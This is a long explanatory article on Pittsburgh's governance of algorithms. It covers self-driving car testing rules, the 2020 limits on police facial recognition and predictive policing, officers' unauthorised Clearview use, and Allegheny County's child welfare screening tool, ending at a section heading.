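# Pittsburgh: rules for police and public algorithms, and AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon

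## Pittsburgh's governments, universities and AI industry

Pittsburgh is a city of about 300,000 people in western Pennsylvania. It grew on steel, lost most of that industry in the 1970s and 1980s, and rebuilt much of its economy around hospitals and two neighbouring universities, Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and the University of Pittsburgh (Pitt). CMU has worked on artificial intelligence since the field began, which is partly why the city faced practical questions about AI early. In 2016 self-driving cars began carrying passengers on its streets, and the surrounding county began using a statistical model to score reports of child maltreatment. In 2020 the city council restricted police use of facial recognition and predictive policing.

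An algorithm is a set of steps for turning an input into an output, whether a person or a computer carries them out. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns in past data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a machine learning model that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Public agencies around Pittsburgh have mostly argued over fairly small models that produce a score or a possible match, while CMU's safety researchers mostly study language models.

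### Who governs what

The city runs the Pittsburgh Bureau of Police and maintains its own streets. Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh and 129 other municipalities, runs child welfare through its Department of Human Services, under state supervision. The state runs the Pennsylvania Justice Network (JNET), which gives police access to a photo database with facial recognition, and writes the laws on vehicles and drivers.

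A rule from Pittsburgh's council therefore binds the city's own officers but not the state agency that holds the photographs, the police of the next town or the county's caseworkers. Pittsburgh has a home rule charter, which lets the council legislate on local matters without asking the state first, but only where state law leaves the matter open. The state legislature can take a subject away from the city at any time, as it did in 2022 with self-driving cars.

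### Carnegie Mellon and AI

In 1955 and 1956 Herbert Simon, a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now CMU), wrote a program called the Logic Theorist with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation. The program searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It worked backwards from each theorem, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that implied it, and used rules of thumb to choose which paths to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Many historians call it the first AI program. Simon, Newell and Shaw wrote all its rules by hand instead of training it on data.

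Newell joined Simon in Pittsburgh, and the university later expanded into robotics, founding its Robotics Institute in 1979. Ten years later a doctoral student, Dean Pomerleau, got a small neural network (a machine learning model loosely patterned on brain cells) to steer a van from camera images. In 1995 a later CMU system steered a minivan for about 98 per cent of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while two researchers worked the pedals. A CMU team won the US Defense Department's 2007 race for driverless cars in mock city traffic. The team's technical director, Chris Urmson, later led Google's self-driving project and then co-founded Aurora, a driverless vehicle company headquartered in Pittsburgh.

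AI safety is a newer area of research at Carnegie Mellon. Zico Kolter, who heads the university's Machine Learning Department, co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan and sits on OpenAI's board.

Carnegie Mellon University announced a $500 million donation to its School of Computer Science on 30 September 2026 (*$500M Gift Will Fuel Next Era of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon*, 2026). The same day, Franklin (2026) reported in *CMU got a record $3 billion donation toward a new campus* that the billionaire Kenneth Griffin was giving the university $3 billion, most of it for a campus in Miami and $1 billion for Pittsburgh. The $500 million may be part of the $3 billion, so adding them could count the same money twice. In October, Carnegie Mellon's president, Farnam Jahanian, told technology executives in Washington that the university was ready to make "bold bets" on AI (Franklin, 2026,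 *CMU, Pitt embrace AI as region debates data centers*).

Academic researchers elsewhere in the country are most likely to deal with Pittsburgh through the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. According to the centre's *PSC40*, CMU, Pitt and the Westinghouse Corporation founded it in 1986 after the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for proposals for supercomputing centres. Its main machine, Bridges-2, has run since March 2021 and is free for academic users. Researchers apply for time through ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on supercomputers, or through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, a federal trial of shared computing for AI.

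Bridges-2 is small by AI standards. ACCESS's *PSC Bridges-2 GPU* lists 46 computing nodes with eight graphics processors each, or 368 in total. Of these, 80 are H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies bought in bulk from 2023, and 264 are V100s, a design from 2017. By comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. A university group can use Bridges-2 to study an openly released model or train a small one, but not to train a leading language model.

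The centre also offers Neocortex, built around processors made by Cerebras, each occupying an entire silicon wafer. Users reach the current CS-3 generation through Cerebras's cloud, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Fall 2025 Neocortex Webinar All Slides* (2025), and more units can be added on demand, according to ACCESS's *PSC Neocortex CS*. A third machine, Anton 3, only simulates the motion of biological molecules.

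Carnegie Mellon University's *NSF awards $10M for Next-Generation Supercomputer at Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center* describes Bridges-3, the successor to Bridges-2, which will use Nvidia's newer B200 processors. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is due to start building it in early 2027, and the centre expects full operation that summer. The $10 million award is a respectable research grant but tiny compared with the sums that companies pledged on the same campus in July 2025.

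CMU's policy work on AI is based mainly in Heinz College, its school of public policy and information systems, and in the Block Center for Technology and Society, which funds research on how new technology changes work, government and daily life. Ramayya Krishnan, then dean of Heinz College, testified to a Senate subcommittee on AI transparency in September 2023 and urged that federal agencies adopt the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. A year later NIST awarded CMU $6 million for a joint centre on testing and evaluating AI systems. NIST's framework is voluntary for companies, so through this work CMU can offer methods and advice but cannot require anyone to follow them.

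### Self-driving cars, the first test

Uber came to Pittsburgh to hire from CMU, and in 2015 it recruited about forty staff from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center. In September 2016 it began offering selected customers rides in self-driving Ford Fusions, with an Uber employee behind the wheel. Pennsylvania had few rules for such cars as long as a licensed driver sat in them. Mayor Bill Peduto welcomed the company without getting written commitments from it, and within a year he was publicly complaining that the city had received little in return.

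On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Karina Ricks, Pittsburgh's transport director, told Santanam (2019), in *Autonomous car testing plan aims to boost public confidence*, that city officials were already drafting guidelines but that the death "raised the urgency". Peduto signed an executive order on 4 March 2019. The City of Pittsburgh's *Transformative Policies for Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Development* (2019) called it the first of its kind by any city in the world.

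By then five organisations were testing in Pittsburgh: Uber, Aurora, Aptiv, CMU and Argo AI, a start-up financed by Ford and later Volkswagen. TribLive, a regional news site, reported that together they had 1,300 people working on the testing locally, and that their test cars, each with two operators aboard, were in 32 of the city's 90 neighbourhoods. Peduto's order made the city's Department of Mobility and Infrastructure their main point of contact and, according to AASHTO Journal's *‘Pittsburgh Principles’ for Testing Autonomous Vehicles Held up as ‘National Model’*, committed it to publishing annual reports. The law firm Eckert Seamans wrote in *Pittsburgh Mayor Signs Executive Order Regarding Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2019) that the department was also to write testing guidelines to complement the state's.

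Coverage at the time differed on whether the guidelines were binding. Santanam wrote that companies "will have to" report any crash with injuries at once, while KDKA Radio, after talking to Ricks, described the guidelines as voluntary. KDKA's description fits the legal form better, because a mayor's executive order directs the mayor's own departments, and creating a duty for private companies would ordinarily take an ordinance or a state law. The city got information and a working relationship, which is more than it had in 2016, because the companies agreed. All five sent representatives to the signing.

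Act 130, a state law signed on 3 November 2022, then legalised commercial driverless operation and made Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, its only regulator. The text in Justia's *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2023) supersedes "all ordinances, policies and rules of a local authority" on highly automated vehicles. The word "policies" looks broad enough to cover even a voluntary city guideline. Municipalities keep their ordinary police powers over traffic, provided they do not single out automated vehicles. Pittsburgh can still close a street or set rules for all cars on it, but it can no longer set conditions specifically for driverless testing.

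PennDOT's own oversight is light. An operator applies for a certificate of compliance by submitting contact details, proof of insurance and a safety management plan, and by agreeing to follow federal law and the state vehicle code. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) called this self-certification. An application counts as approved unless PennDOT rejects it within 30 days. The certificate covers operation with or without a human driver. The act took effect in July 2023, and PennDOT adopted detailed guidelines in 2024. By then, Transport Topics reported, PennDOT had certified Aurora, Motional, Perrone Robotics, Mapless AI and CMU.

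Meanwhile, the industry the city had tried to oversee was shrinking. In December 2020, Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora and invest $400 million in Aurora. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, which closed in October 2022, eight days before the governor signed Act 130. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

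Aurora survived by turning to freight. In spring 2025 it began running trucks between Dallas and Houston with no human driving, and by the start of 2026 it had a second driverless route, from Fort Worth to El Paso. Its engineers work in Pittsburgh, but its driverless trucks operate commercially in Texas, so the city has even less say over the finished trucks than it had over the prototypes.

### The July 2025 energy and AI summit

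On 15 July 2025 CMU hosted the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit. Dave McCormick, a Republican US senator for Pennsylvania, convened it and President Donald Trump was the main speaker. More than 900 business and technology leaders attended, according to CMU's *A Message About the Fence and Discourse at CMU* (2025). McCormick announced over $90 billion of private investment in the state. The White House's *ICYMI* (2025) put the total at more than $92 billion.

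Roughly $50 billion of that was for energy and $40 billion for data centres, the buildings full of processors that train and run AI models. That breakdown comes from *One Year Later, Pennsylvania’s Energy and Innovation Summit Investments Are on Track* (2026), from Senator Dave McCormick's office. The pledges below come from the office's project-by-project table, *2025 Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet* (2026). That table is the sponsor's own account, and later reporting fills in some of the status column.

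| Pledge | Amount | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone and QTS, data centres and power, north-east Pennsylvania | $25bn | Purchase of about 1,700 acres complete |
| PA Data Center Partners and PowerHouse, data centres near Carlisle | $15bn | Construction under way |
| FirstEnergy, electricity grid | $15bn | Upgrades under way |
| Homer City power plant, purchase of natural gas | $15bn | Plant under construction, first two turbines in place by November |
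| PPL, electricity transmission | $6.8bn | More data centres waiting to connect; no construction figures |
| CoreWeave, data centre in Lancaster | $6bn | First phase under construction |
| Energy Capital Partners, data centre in York County | $5bn | Site sold |

Google pledged $25 billion over two years, the same amount as Blackstone. The American Public Power Association reported that Google's pledge covers the whole region served by PJM, the electricity grid that Pennsylvania shares with a dozen other states, so none of the money has to be spent in Pennsylvania.

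The headline total also combines different kinds of figures. Homer City's $15 billion is a contract to buy fuel. The $6 billion listed for Westinghouse, the nuclear company based outside Pittsburgh, is an estimate of the economic effect of building ten reactors. The amounts on the fact sheet add up to about $108 billion, or $93 billion without the Carlisle project, which McCormick's office says the summit only "previewed".

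It is hard to quantify how much of the investment was new. WHYY's *Trump promotes energy and tech investments at a summit in Pennsylvania* (2025) reported that some of the projects on the list from Senator McCormick's office were already in progress, while others were new. McCormick told Hall (2025), in *McCormick and Trump tout $90 billion for Pa. in AI development*, that companies had been working on these deals, "in some cases, for a long time", and that the offer of a national stage was meant to get them to finish sooner. By his account, the summit sped up some investments and publicized all of them. CMU's own share was tiny: $2 million from Anthropic for energy research and cybersecurity education, and $2.5 million from Meta for start-ups with ties to the university.

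Many people on campus had not wanted the event. TribLive reported that a petition against hosting it had 1,452 signatures by the eve of the summit, about 600 from students, 300 from alumni and the rest from faculty and staff. They objected mostly to Trump's cuts to research funding, revocation of student visas and investigations of diversity programmes. Carrie McDonough, a chemistry professor, said the Trump administration had terminated some of her projects. Students painted "CMU Community Says Stop The Summit" on the Fence, the campus's traditional message board, and told Pittsburgh City Paper that Jahanian had it painted over.

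AI itself came up more in the city than on campus. Axios' *Trump visit sparks protests at Pittsburgh AI summit* (2025) recorded fears that data centres would increase fracking and water use, and that an influx of technology firms would push up rents. Police used pepper spray on about two dozen people at the end of the day. Jahanian defended the summit in an open letter as a chance to advance the university's mission. Two days after the summit, he told a staff meeting that withdrawing Trump's invitation would have been "nothing short of malpractice", according to a recording later obtained by Public Source (2026).

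A year later, McCormick's office counted 19 of 20 investments as "on track", but their progress varied widely. Homer City, about 50 miles east of Pittsburgh, had around 1,300 workers on site in July 2026, and WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026) showed its first two gas turbines in place in November. The plant should produce its first power in 2028. Blackstone's project, the largest, had land. Blackstone's president said at the summit that construction would start by the end of 2028, so the project can stay on schedule for two more years without a finished building. The fact sheet gives no figure for money spent so far on the seven pledges in the table above.

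At the summit Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, had promised speed and said that the state would hold companies to their commitments. On 18 August 2026, with an election coming and voters turning against data centres, he signed an order that removed them from the state's fast-track permit programme and set new conditions for developers. Malone (2026) reported in *Shapiro’s pivot* that data centres had made up more than half the projects in the programme, and found in late October that none of the developers that had received fast-track treatment had accepted the new terms. Amazon and QTS accepted them on 4 December for projects in three north-eastern counties. Jad (2026) suggested in *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro’s data center requirements* that the agreement could set the standard for anything Amazon builds around Pittsburgh.

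## The 2020 limits on police facial recognition and predictive policing

When Pittsburgh's council took up facial recognition and predictive policing in August 2020, the city's police had already used both. For almost three years they had patrolled places that a Carnegie Mellon forecasting program picked out, and they could search for suspects' faces in the state's photo database. The forecasting had stopped by August, but the law that council passed in September allowed the face searches to continue.

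### The hot spot program

Predictive policing uses past crime data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Pittsburgh's program forecast only places. Metro21, a smart cities institute at CMU, developed it with the police starting in 2017. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes how it worked.

The researchers divided the city into squares 500 feet on a side. They wanted to predict homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults, excluding domestic incidents. To choose a forecasting method, they tested ten models on five years of police data (206,150 crime reports and about a million 911 calls). Each model forecast every week from the weeks before it.

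No single model both located the most crime and spread patrols around the city, so the researchers used two. "Chronic" hot spots were the squares with the highest average of serious violent crimes over the previous 12 months. This average identified the worst few per cent of squares better than the more elaborate models did. "Temporary" hot spots came from a small neural network, which used recent crimes and 911 calls to forecast how far crime in each square would differ from its average in the coming week. It could detect a flare-up, such as a gang dispute, on a normally quiet street.

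Every week, each of the six police zones got three chronic and three temporary hot spots, for a total of 36 squares covering 0.5 per cent of the city. The bureau asked officers to spend 15 minutes per shift in each square between calls, and to talk to residents rather than crack down on minor offences. Each square got about 35 minutes a day, against a target of 45.

The trial ran from November 2017 to November 2018. The researchers split each zone into halves with similar areas and histories of violent crime, and patrols alternated between the halves each week. The models also picked hot spots in the half without patrols that week, but the researchers withheld those locations from the police to see what happened in equally risky places under ordinary policing.

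Patrolled hot spots had 25.3 per cent less serious violent crime than these control hot spots, a difference of 24 crimes over the year (roughly 71 against 95). Crime fell only in the hot spots that officers patrolled on foot, not in those they patrolled only by car, and the researchers found no sign that it had moved to neighbouring squares. Police made four arrests during or shortly after more than 24,000 patrols.

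Those 24 crimes amount to 1.6 per cent of the city's serious violent crime that year. Nineteen of them were at chronic hot spots, which police could have found with a spreadsheet, and five were at hot spots the neural network picked. The control squares also got far fewer patrols, about two a week compared with 13. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that extra foot patrols prevent some violence at known trouble spots. It is much weaker evidence for the forecasting, because nobody tested the same number of patrols at places that police commanders would have picked themselves. The network clearly did spread the patrols out, since its hot spots covered 9 per cent of the city over the year, compared with 1.8 per cent for the chronic ones.

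### Objections and the 2020 suspension

Critics mostly objected to the data. Police records contain the crimes that residents report and officers find, so a heavily policed neighbourhood can appear to have more crime than a lightly policed one. If a program then directs more officers there, they record more offences, and the program's next forecast directs even more officers there. David Widder, a CMU doctoral student who had researched the ethics of AI in policing, told council in September 2020 that such "feedback loops" would "further the criminalization of Pittsburgh's Black communities" (Davidson 2020, *Pittsburgh City Council told facial recognition bill should be stronger*).

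The developers had anticipated feedback loops, which are worst for victimless offences such as drug possession because officers have more choice over whether to look for them. Fitzpatrick and colleagues therefore forecast only serious violence, which people are likely to report whether or not police are around. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*, the models used no data on race, income or individual people. Widder had named historical arrests as a source of bias, but the police said the program's data excluded arrests and traffic stops.

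That is a good answer on arrests, but it leaves open whether people in different neighbourhoods report violence at the same rate. The researchers said this question needed more study.

They had no comparable answer on secrecy. The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, a group of academics, lawyers and community leaders hosted by the University of Pittsburgh, found no information about the program on any city website and no effort to consult residents before the patrols began. It knew of no outside review. Several members found the early results compelling and thought the forecasts probably improved on officers' own judgement, while others distrusted the data. All agreed that the secrecy was reason enough to suspend the program.

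In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, the task force asked Mayor Bill Peduto to keep the program suspended. Peduto agreed, writing that he shared its concerns about bias. The program had been idle since its funding ended in December 2019, so his decision only prevented a restart. Peduto suggested sending social workers to hot spots instead, but his office did not answer when Route Fifty (2020), a news site for state and local officials, asked whether anyone was working on it.

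### Face searches through JNET

Facial recognition compares a face in an image with a database of faces to suggest who the person is. Pittsburgh's police had not bought any such software, and their written policy was that the bureau "does not use facial recognition software or programs". They did have access to JNET, the state's system.

The newsroom PublicSource reported in August 2020 that JNET's photos came from driver's licences, state and county prisons, and parole and probation offices. The licence photos cover most adults in Pennsylvania, including people the police have never arrested. An officer submits a picture, which may come from social media, and the software looks for possible matches. Cara Cruz, a spokeswoman for the city's Department of Public Safety, said that police treat a match as a lead and never as a positive identification.

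After the protests of May and June 2020, a joint group of local, state and federal investigators charged 32 people. In one rioting and burglary case, the group's social media specialist obtained a photo and passed it to intelligence officers for a "facial recognition query", which identified a suspect. When PublicSource asked how this fitted the bureau's policy, Cruz replied that the bureau had not acquired any facial recognition technology and that JNET was available to every police force in the state. That explains why the city had no purchase to disclose, but the policy was about using the software, which the bureau had done.

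Officers had also misused JNET in other ways. The task force counted nine disciplinary actions connected with it in 2019 and four in 2020, though these may not have involved face searches.

### What the ordinance requires

Corey O'Connor, who chaired council's public safety committee, introduced a bill on 25 August 2020 to add § 116.15 to the City Code. He conceded that the city had already stopped its forecasting program, but told Pittsburgh City Paper (2020) that he wanted police to have to "make the case" to council if they wanted to restart it.

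City Paper published the draft of Pittsburgh City Council's *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances at Title One*. Council amended the bill before passing it, so the draft shows the law's design but not its final wording.

The draft defines facial recognition as software that analyses faces "without a subject's knowledge or consent" to identify or track people at a distance, or to infer things such as their emotions and associations. It defines predictive policing as the use of any program or device to predict crime, including likely offenders, victims or places, so it covers the hot spot program.

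Under the draft, the Department of Public Safety, which runs the police, may not obtain, keep or use either technology without council's approval. It also may not use information that "another entity" has gathered with one. Council must pass a resolution to approve a use, after finding that the use would not sustain bias, that it carries "no risk" to residents' civil rights and liberties, and that peer-reviewed research supports the technology for that purpose.

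Taken literally, "no risk" would rule out almost everything, because even a very accurate system will sometimes point to the wrong person. But council makes the finding itself, and the draft does not require an outside review. The department has to tell council what the technology is for, which employees will use it, what training they have had, and how it will protect and eventually delete the data.

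The limits exempt many technologies, including body cameras, security cameras on city property, cameras that record traffic violations, and gunshot detectors, as long as nobody combines them with unapproved facial recognition or predictive policing.

Someone harmed by a violation can sue the city for damages. City staff who accidentally receive forbidden information do not break the rule if they did not ask for it and they report it within 30 days. The draft sets no fine and does not bar prosecutors from using evidence that police got unlawfully. Somerville, Massachusetts, went further by requiring annual reports and letting courts exclude such evidence, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a survey by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

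The final bill also had an emergency exception, which the August draft lacked. PublicSource reported that the public safety director may authorise either technology for up to 90 days without asking council. The director must believe that only its "immediate and temporary use" can prevent or respond to imminent death, physical harm, or significant property damage or loss. Because property damage counts, a director could plausibly use the exception after a protest like those of 2020.

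Wendell Hissrich, then the public safety director, had complained that going through "a chain of events" to use the technology would be a problem, according to KDKA's *Legislation To Ban Use of Facial Recognition Software By Pittsburgh Police*. After the amendments, he was still not happy with the law but called it "workable".

### The argument over JNET

The draft does not mention JNET, but its rule on information from "another entity" looks broad enough to cover it. O'Connor still said that the bill preserved police access. He doubted that the city could legally ban a state-run system, given the division of powers between city and state. The bill that passed left JNET available.

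Five computer science students and researchers from CMU and Pitt, including Widder, had asked council on 2 September to ban both technologies completely. They argued that the software was so flawed that requiring a vote of approval would not fix it. A 2019 NIST study found that some algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, according to WPXI's *Target 11 investigates facial recognition technology after Pittsburgh restricts use*. Commander Vic Joseph of the Pittsburgh police told the station that about 80 per cent of the people killed in the city that year were Black, and that taking facial recognition away would underserve them.

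Council passed the bill on 22 September 2020 with eight votes. The ninth member, Anthony Coghill, abstained, saying he was "not up to speed" on the amendments.

Ricky Burgess, who represented several largely Black neighbourhoods, voted for the legislation but called it a "Pinocchio bill" and "irrelevant", because the police were using facial recognition through the state and could continue to do so. He also called it "window dressing" for Black residents (Davidson, 2020, *Mayor Peduto to sign legislation restricting facial recognition in Pittsburgh*).

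Burgess wanted the police to keep JNET's face searches for serious crimes because witnesses to killings in Black neighbourhoods were often unwilling to come forward, as Davidson (2020) reported in *Pittsburgh council debates proposed restrictions on facial recognition program*. Peduto also wanted the police to keep JNET for homicides and rapes, though not for minor crimes. So the legal doubt was only part of the reason JNET survived. The computer scientists wanted a stronger law, while Burgess thought council was taking credit for a law that changed nothing.

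O'Connor replied that the bill was "a very good start". Deborah Gross, another member, said that council could strengthen it later and should not "dither too much". Burgess had the stronger argument about the police's approved practices in September 2020, since the hot spot program was over and JNET was exempt. The supporters were relying on how the law would affect new technology that police might want later. Some officers already had new technology by then, apparently without council's knowledge.

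### Clearview AI

Clearview AI copies photos of people from across the internet and sells police a tool for searching them by face. Its database can include anyone whose picture is online, while a driver's licence database covers a defined set of people.

In April 2021 BuzzFeed News published figures on police use of Clearview around the country, including between 100 and 500 searches by Pittsburgh police from 2018 to February 2020. PublicSource then asked the bureau about its use of Clearview and requested officers' emails under the state's public records law. In May it reported that ten Pittsburgh officers had signed up for trial accounts between December 2019 and December 2020. Seven had accounts in June 2020, at the height of the protests. Someone logged into two officers' accounts after the ordinance passed, which broke city law as well as bureau policy.

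When council took up the bill in August 2020, public safety officials told reporters that the city did not use facial recognition software. They may have believed this, since Cruz said that the officers had acted without the knowledge of command staff, although an email showed that a lieutenant knew some of them were trying the product. A free trial needs no contract or budget line, so the council would not have learned of it through its usual means of overseeing the police.

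The bureau opened an internal investigation after PublicSource's inquiry. In May, it sent officers a memo saying they could use only JNET for facial recognition. A deputy chief reminded them of the ordinance and told them to seek permission before trying free software. Cruz said the searches had led to no arrests or prosecutions. PublicSource did not report that any officers were punished. O'Connor said council and the public needed to know "exactly how and why" officers had used the technology after the law took effect.

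The case shows how much the ordinance depends on police asking permission first. Two officers' accounts stayed in use after the law passed, and outsiders found the violation months later. The right to sue was not much help either, because people whose faces officers had searched would probably never find out, and without an arrest they would struggle to show that they had lost anything.

The law did make a difference once the story was public. A Clearview login, which before September 2020 had breached a policy that the bureau already interpreted loosely, was now illegal, and the bureau had to tell its officers so. The task force, which in 2022 advised local governments to avoid facial recognition altogether, called the exception for JNET "troubling" given the bureau's disciplinary record.

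### Police technology in 2026

It is unclear whether council has ever approved a use of either technology under the ordinance. A 2026 Public Source article on the city's AI rules mentioned no approval and no move by O'Connor, who became mayor that January, to change the law. Public Source asked the Department of Public Safety which AI tools the police were using and whether a formal policy governed them, but the department did not respond. The city has had standards for its employees' use of generative AI since 2024, but it has not published the current ones.

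Traffic Jam, an AI tool made by the Pittsburgh company Marinus Analytics, scans online sex advertisements and images for evidence of trafficking. A co-founder said that the Department of Public Safety had used it since 2015, five years before the limits, and that police usually cite the evidence it finds without naming the tool. It would seem to need council's approval if officers use it to match faces, but the department has not said whether they do.

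The ordinance does not cover ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects and locates gunfire, which the August 2020 draft exempted by category. The city controller, Rachael Heisler, found that 63 per cent of ShotSpotter alerts from 2018 to 2024 led to an arrest or a police report, compared with 61 per cent of 911 calls, Burdelski reported for TribLive. Heisler concluded that the system had improved response times but found no significant fall in overall crime.

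The other is the licence plate reader, a camera that records passing cars. Axios' *The growing fight over Flock cameras* explained that cameras from Flock Safety, the best-known maker, log each vehicle's plate, model, colour and details such as bumper stickers, along with the time. Police can then search for where a car has been. These readers do not analyse faces or forecast crimes, so they meet neither of the draft's definitions, even though their records can reveal a good deal about a person's movements.

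Pittsburgh's police have used plate readers since at least 2015 and feed the data to their real-time crime centre, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Pittsburgh Police Department*. Naccarato (2026) reported in *Pittsburgh doesn’t use Flock cameras* that the city has no contract with Flock, though some retailers do. Deto and Jennings (2026) found in *Flock cameras proliferate across the Pittsburgh region* that Allegheny County has more plate readers than any other county in Pennsylvania.

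Officers have abused these systems too. In 2021 a former officer in Frazer Township, north-east of the city, pleaded guilty to using a system from one of Flock's competitors to stalk his estranged wife. In April 2026 residents of Munhall, a borough just outside Pittsburgh, petitioned for the removal of Flock cameras installed there on a trial basis.

Axios (2026) reported that by September Governor Josh Shapiro wanted Flock cameras banned. State lawmakers were planning a bill that would limit how long police keep license plate data and who they share it with, and impose civil penalties for misuse. Such a law could also apply to police in Frazer and Munhall.

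## The county's child welfare algorithm and the 2022 task force report

In August 2016 Allegheny County began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It was the first automated model of its kind in child welfare. The county published far more about it than the city did about its hot spot program, so outside researchers could examine it in detail, but they still disagree about whether it treats families fairly.

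### From a phone call to a score

When someone, often a teacher, doctor or relative, reports a concern about a child, state staff sort the report by type. The county must investigate alleged abuse, such as sexual or serious physical abuse, so it uses the AFST only for the other reports, about four in five, which mostly concern neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. County employees called screeners decide whether to send each of these reports for investigation, known as screening it in, or close it at the call stage.

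The screener reviews the allegation and runs the AFST. The tool draws on the county's Data Warehouse, which joins records from many public agencies. According to the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, the AFST uses child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. It looks up everyone connected with the report, including parents, other children in the home and the alleged perpetrator. Race is not one of its inputs.

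*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the model estimates each child's chance of being removed from home by a court within two years if the county investigates. The model converts that estimate into a score from 1 to 20, which is a rank rather than a probability. A score of 20 means that the child is in the 5% with the highest estimated risk. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

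If that score is 18 or more and any child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and closing the report requires a supervisor's approval. Since October 2019, a low-risk notice has appeared when no score is above 12 and no child is 6 or younger. It recommends closing the report, but the screener can ignore it without anyone's approval. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and makes a recommendation to a supervisor. Investigators and judges never see the score.

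From December 2016 to November 2018, staff followed the high-risk default only 61 per cent of the time, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The county has therefore overstated the default by calling it "mandatory".

The model is moderately accurate. An internal county report from 2019 gave it an AUC of 0.72, according to *Better Together?* (2025). This means that if you picked at random one child whom a court later removed from home and one whom it did not, the model would give the first child the higher score about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

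The model also predicts whether a child will be removed from home, rather than harm itself. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". But a child can suffer harm that nobody notices, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home. The county argues that the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency because a judge decides on removal, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county taking part. The county also compared scores with records from UPMC Children's Hospital and found that children with higher scores were more likely to have visits that suggested maltreatment.

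### The county's case and the before-and-after studies

Screeners could look up the same records by hand before 2016, but they had little guidance on how to weigh them, and the county could not tell whether they had done so. They also rarely learned how a case turned out. The county's analysis found that they had screened out 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones.

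The argument for the AFST rests mainly on these two figures, but their meaning depends on how the county measured risk. If it used the model's own scores, which seems likely, the figures measure how often screeners disagreed with the model, and only indirectly how often screeners were wrong.

The county hired Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool's effects. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported after the tool was fully running. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator took further action, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy rose at first, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children than for white children. The researchers found no sign that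 screeners had become more consistent with one another, although they had only 11 screeners to compare.

The county's summary of this evaluation emphasised that the racial gap in how often investigators opened a case had narrowed. The county said this was largely because investigators opened more cases on white children.

A second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), covered the newer model that the county introduced in November 2018. It compared children reported before the tool with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. The share of children screened in rose by 2 percentage points, mostly among those with high scores. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points. They also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, where the AFST had no role, so the tool can account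 for only part of the drop. The researchers warned that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes around it, or tell what would have happened without the COVID-19 pandemic, which overlapped with most of the later period.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in its *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) that the racial gap in removals had closed by 100 per cent and the gap in investigations by 32 per cent. But its table marks neither change as statistically significant.

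Rittenhouse and colleagues had better data on race. They examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019, leaving out the abuse reports that the county must investigate. Before the AFST, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. That gap shrank by 3.3 points after the county introduced the tool. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, it shrank by 6 points, or about two-thirds, which suggests that the high-risk default caused much of the reduction. The gap in removals within three months fell by about half, although this result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance in the researchers' preferred analysis.

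Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the share of reports that screeners closed, only for a court to remove a child within six months, fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black children. Among reports with the highest scores, however, more investigations ended without a removal. Some of those families may have got useful help, while others went through an intrusive investigation for nothing.

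Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the AFST, still work with the county, and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. They disclosed this and the paper passed peer review, but their ties are still a reason to want independent researchers to confirm the result.

The best-designed test of a similar tool took place in Colorado, where researchers randomized child welfare teams' access to scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced both children's hospital stays for injuries and racial disparities. But only 4 per cent of the children were Black, and the tool did not make investigation the default, so the results may not apply to Pittsburgh.

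### How screeners use the score

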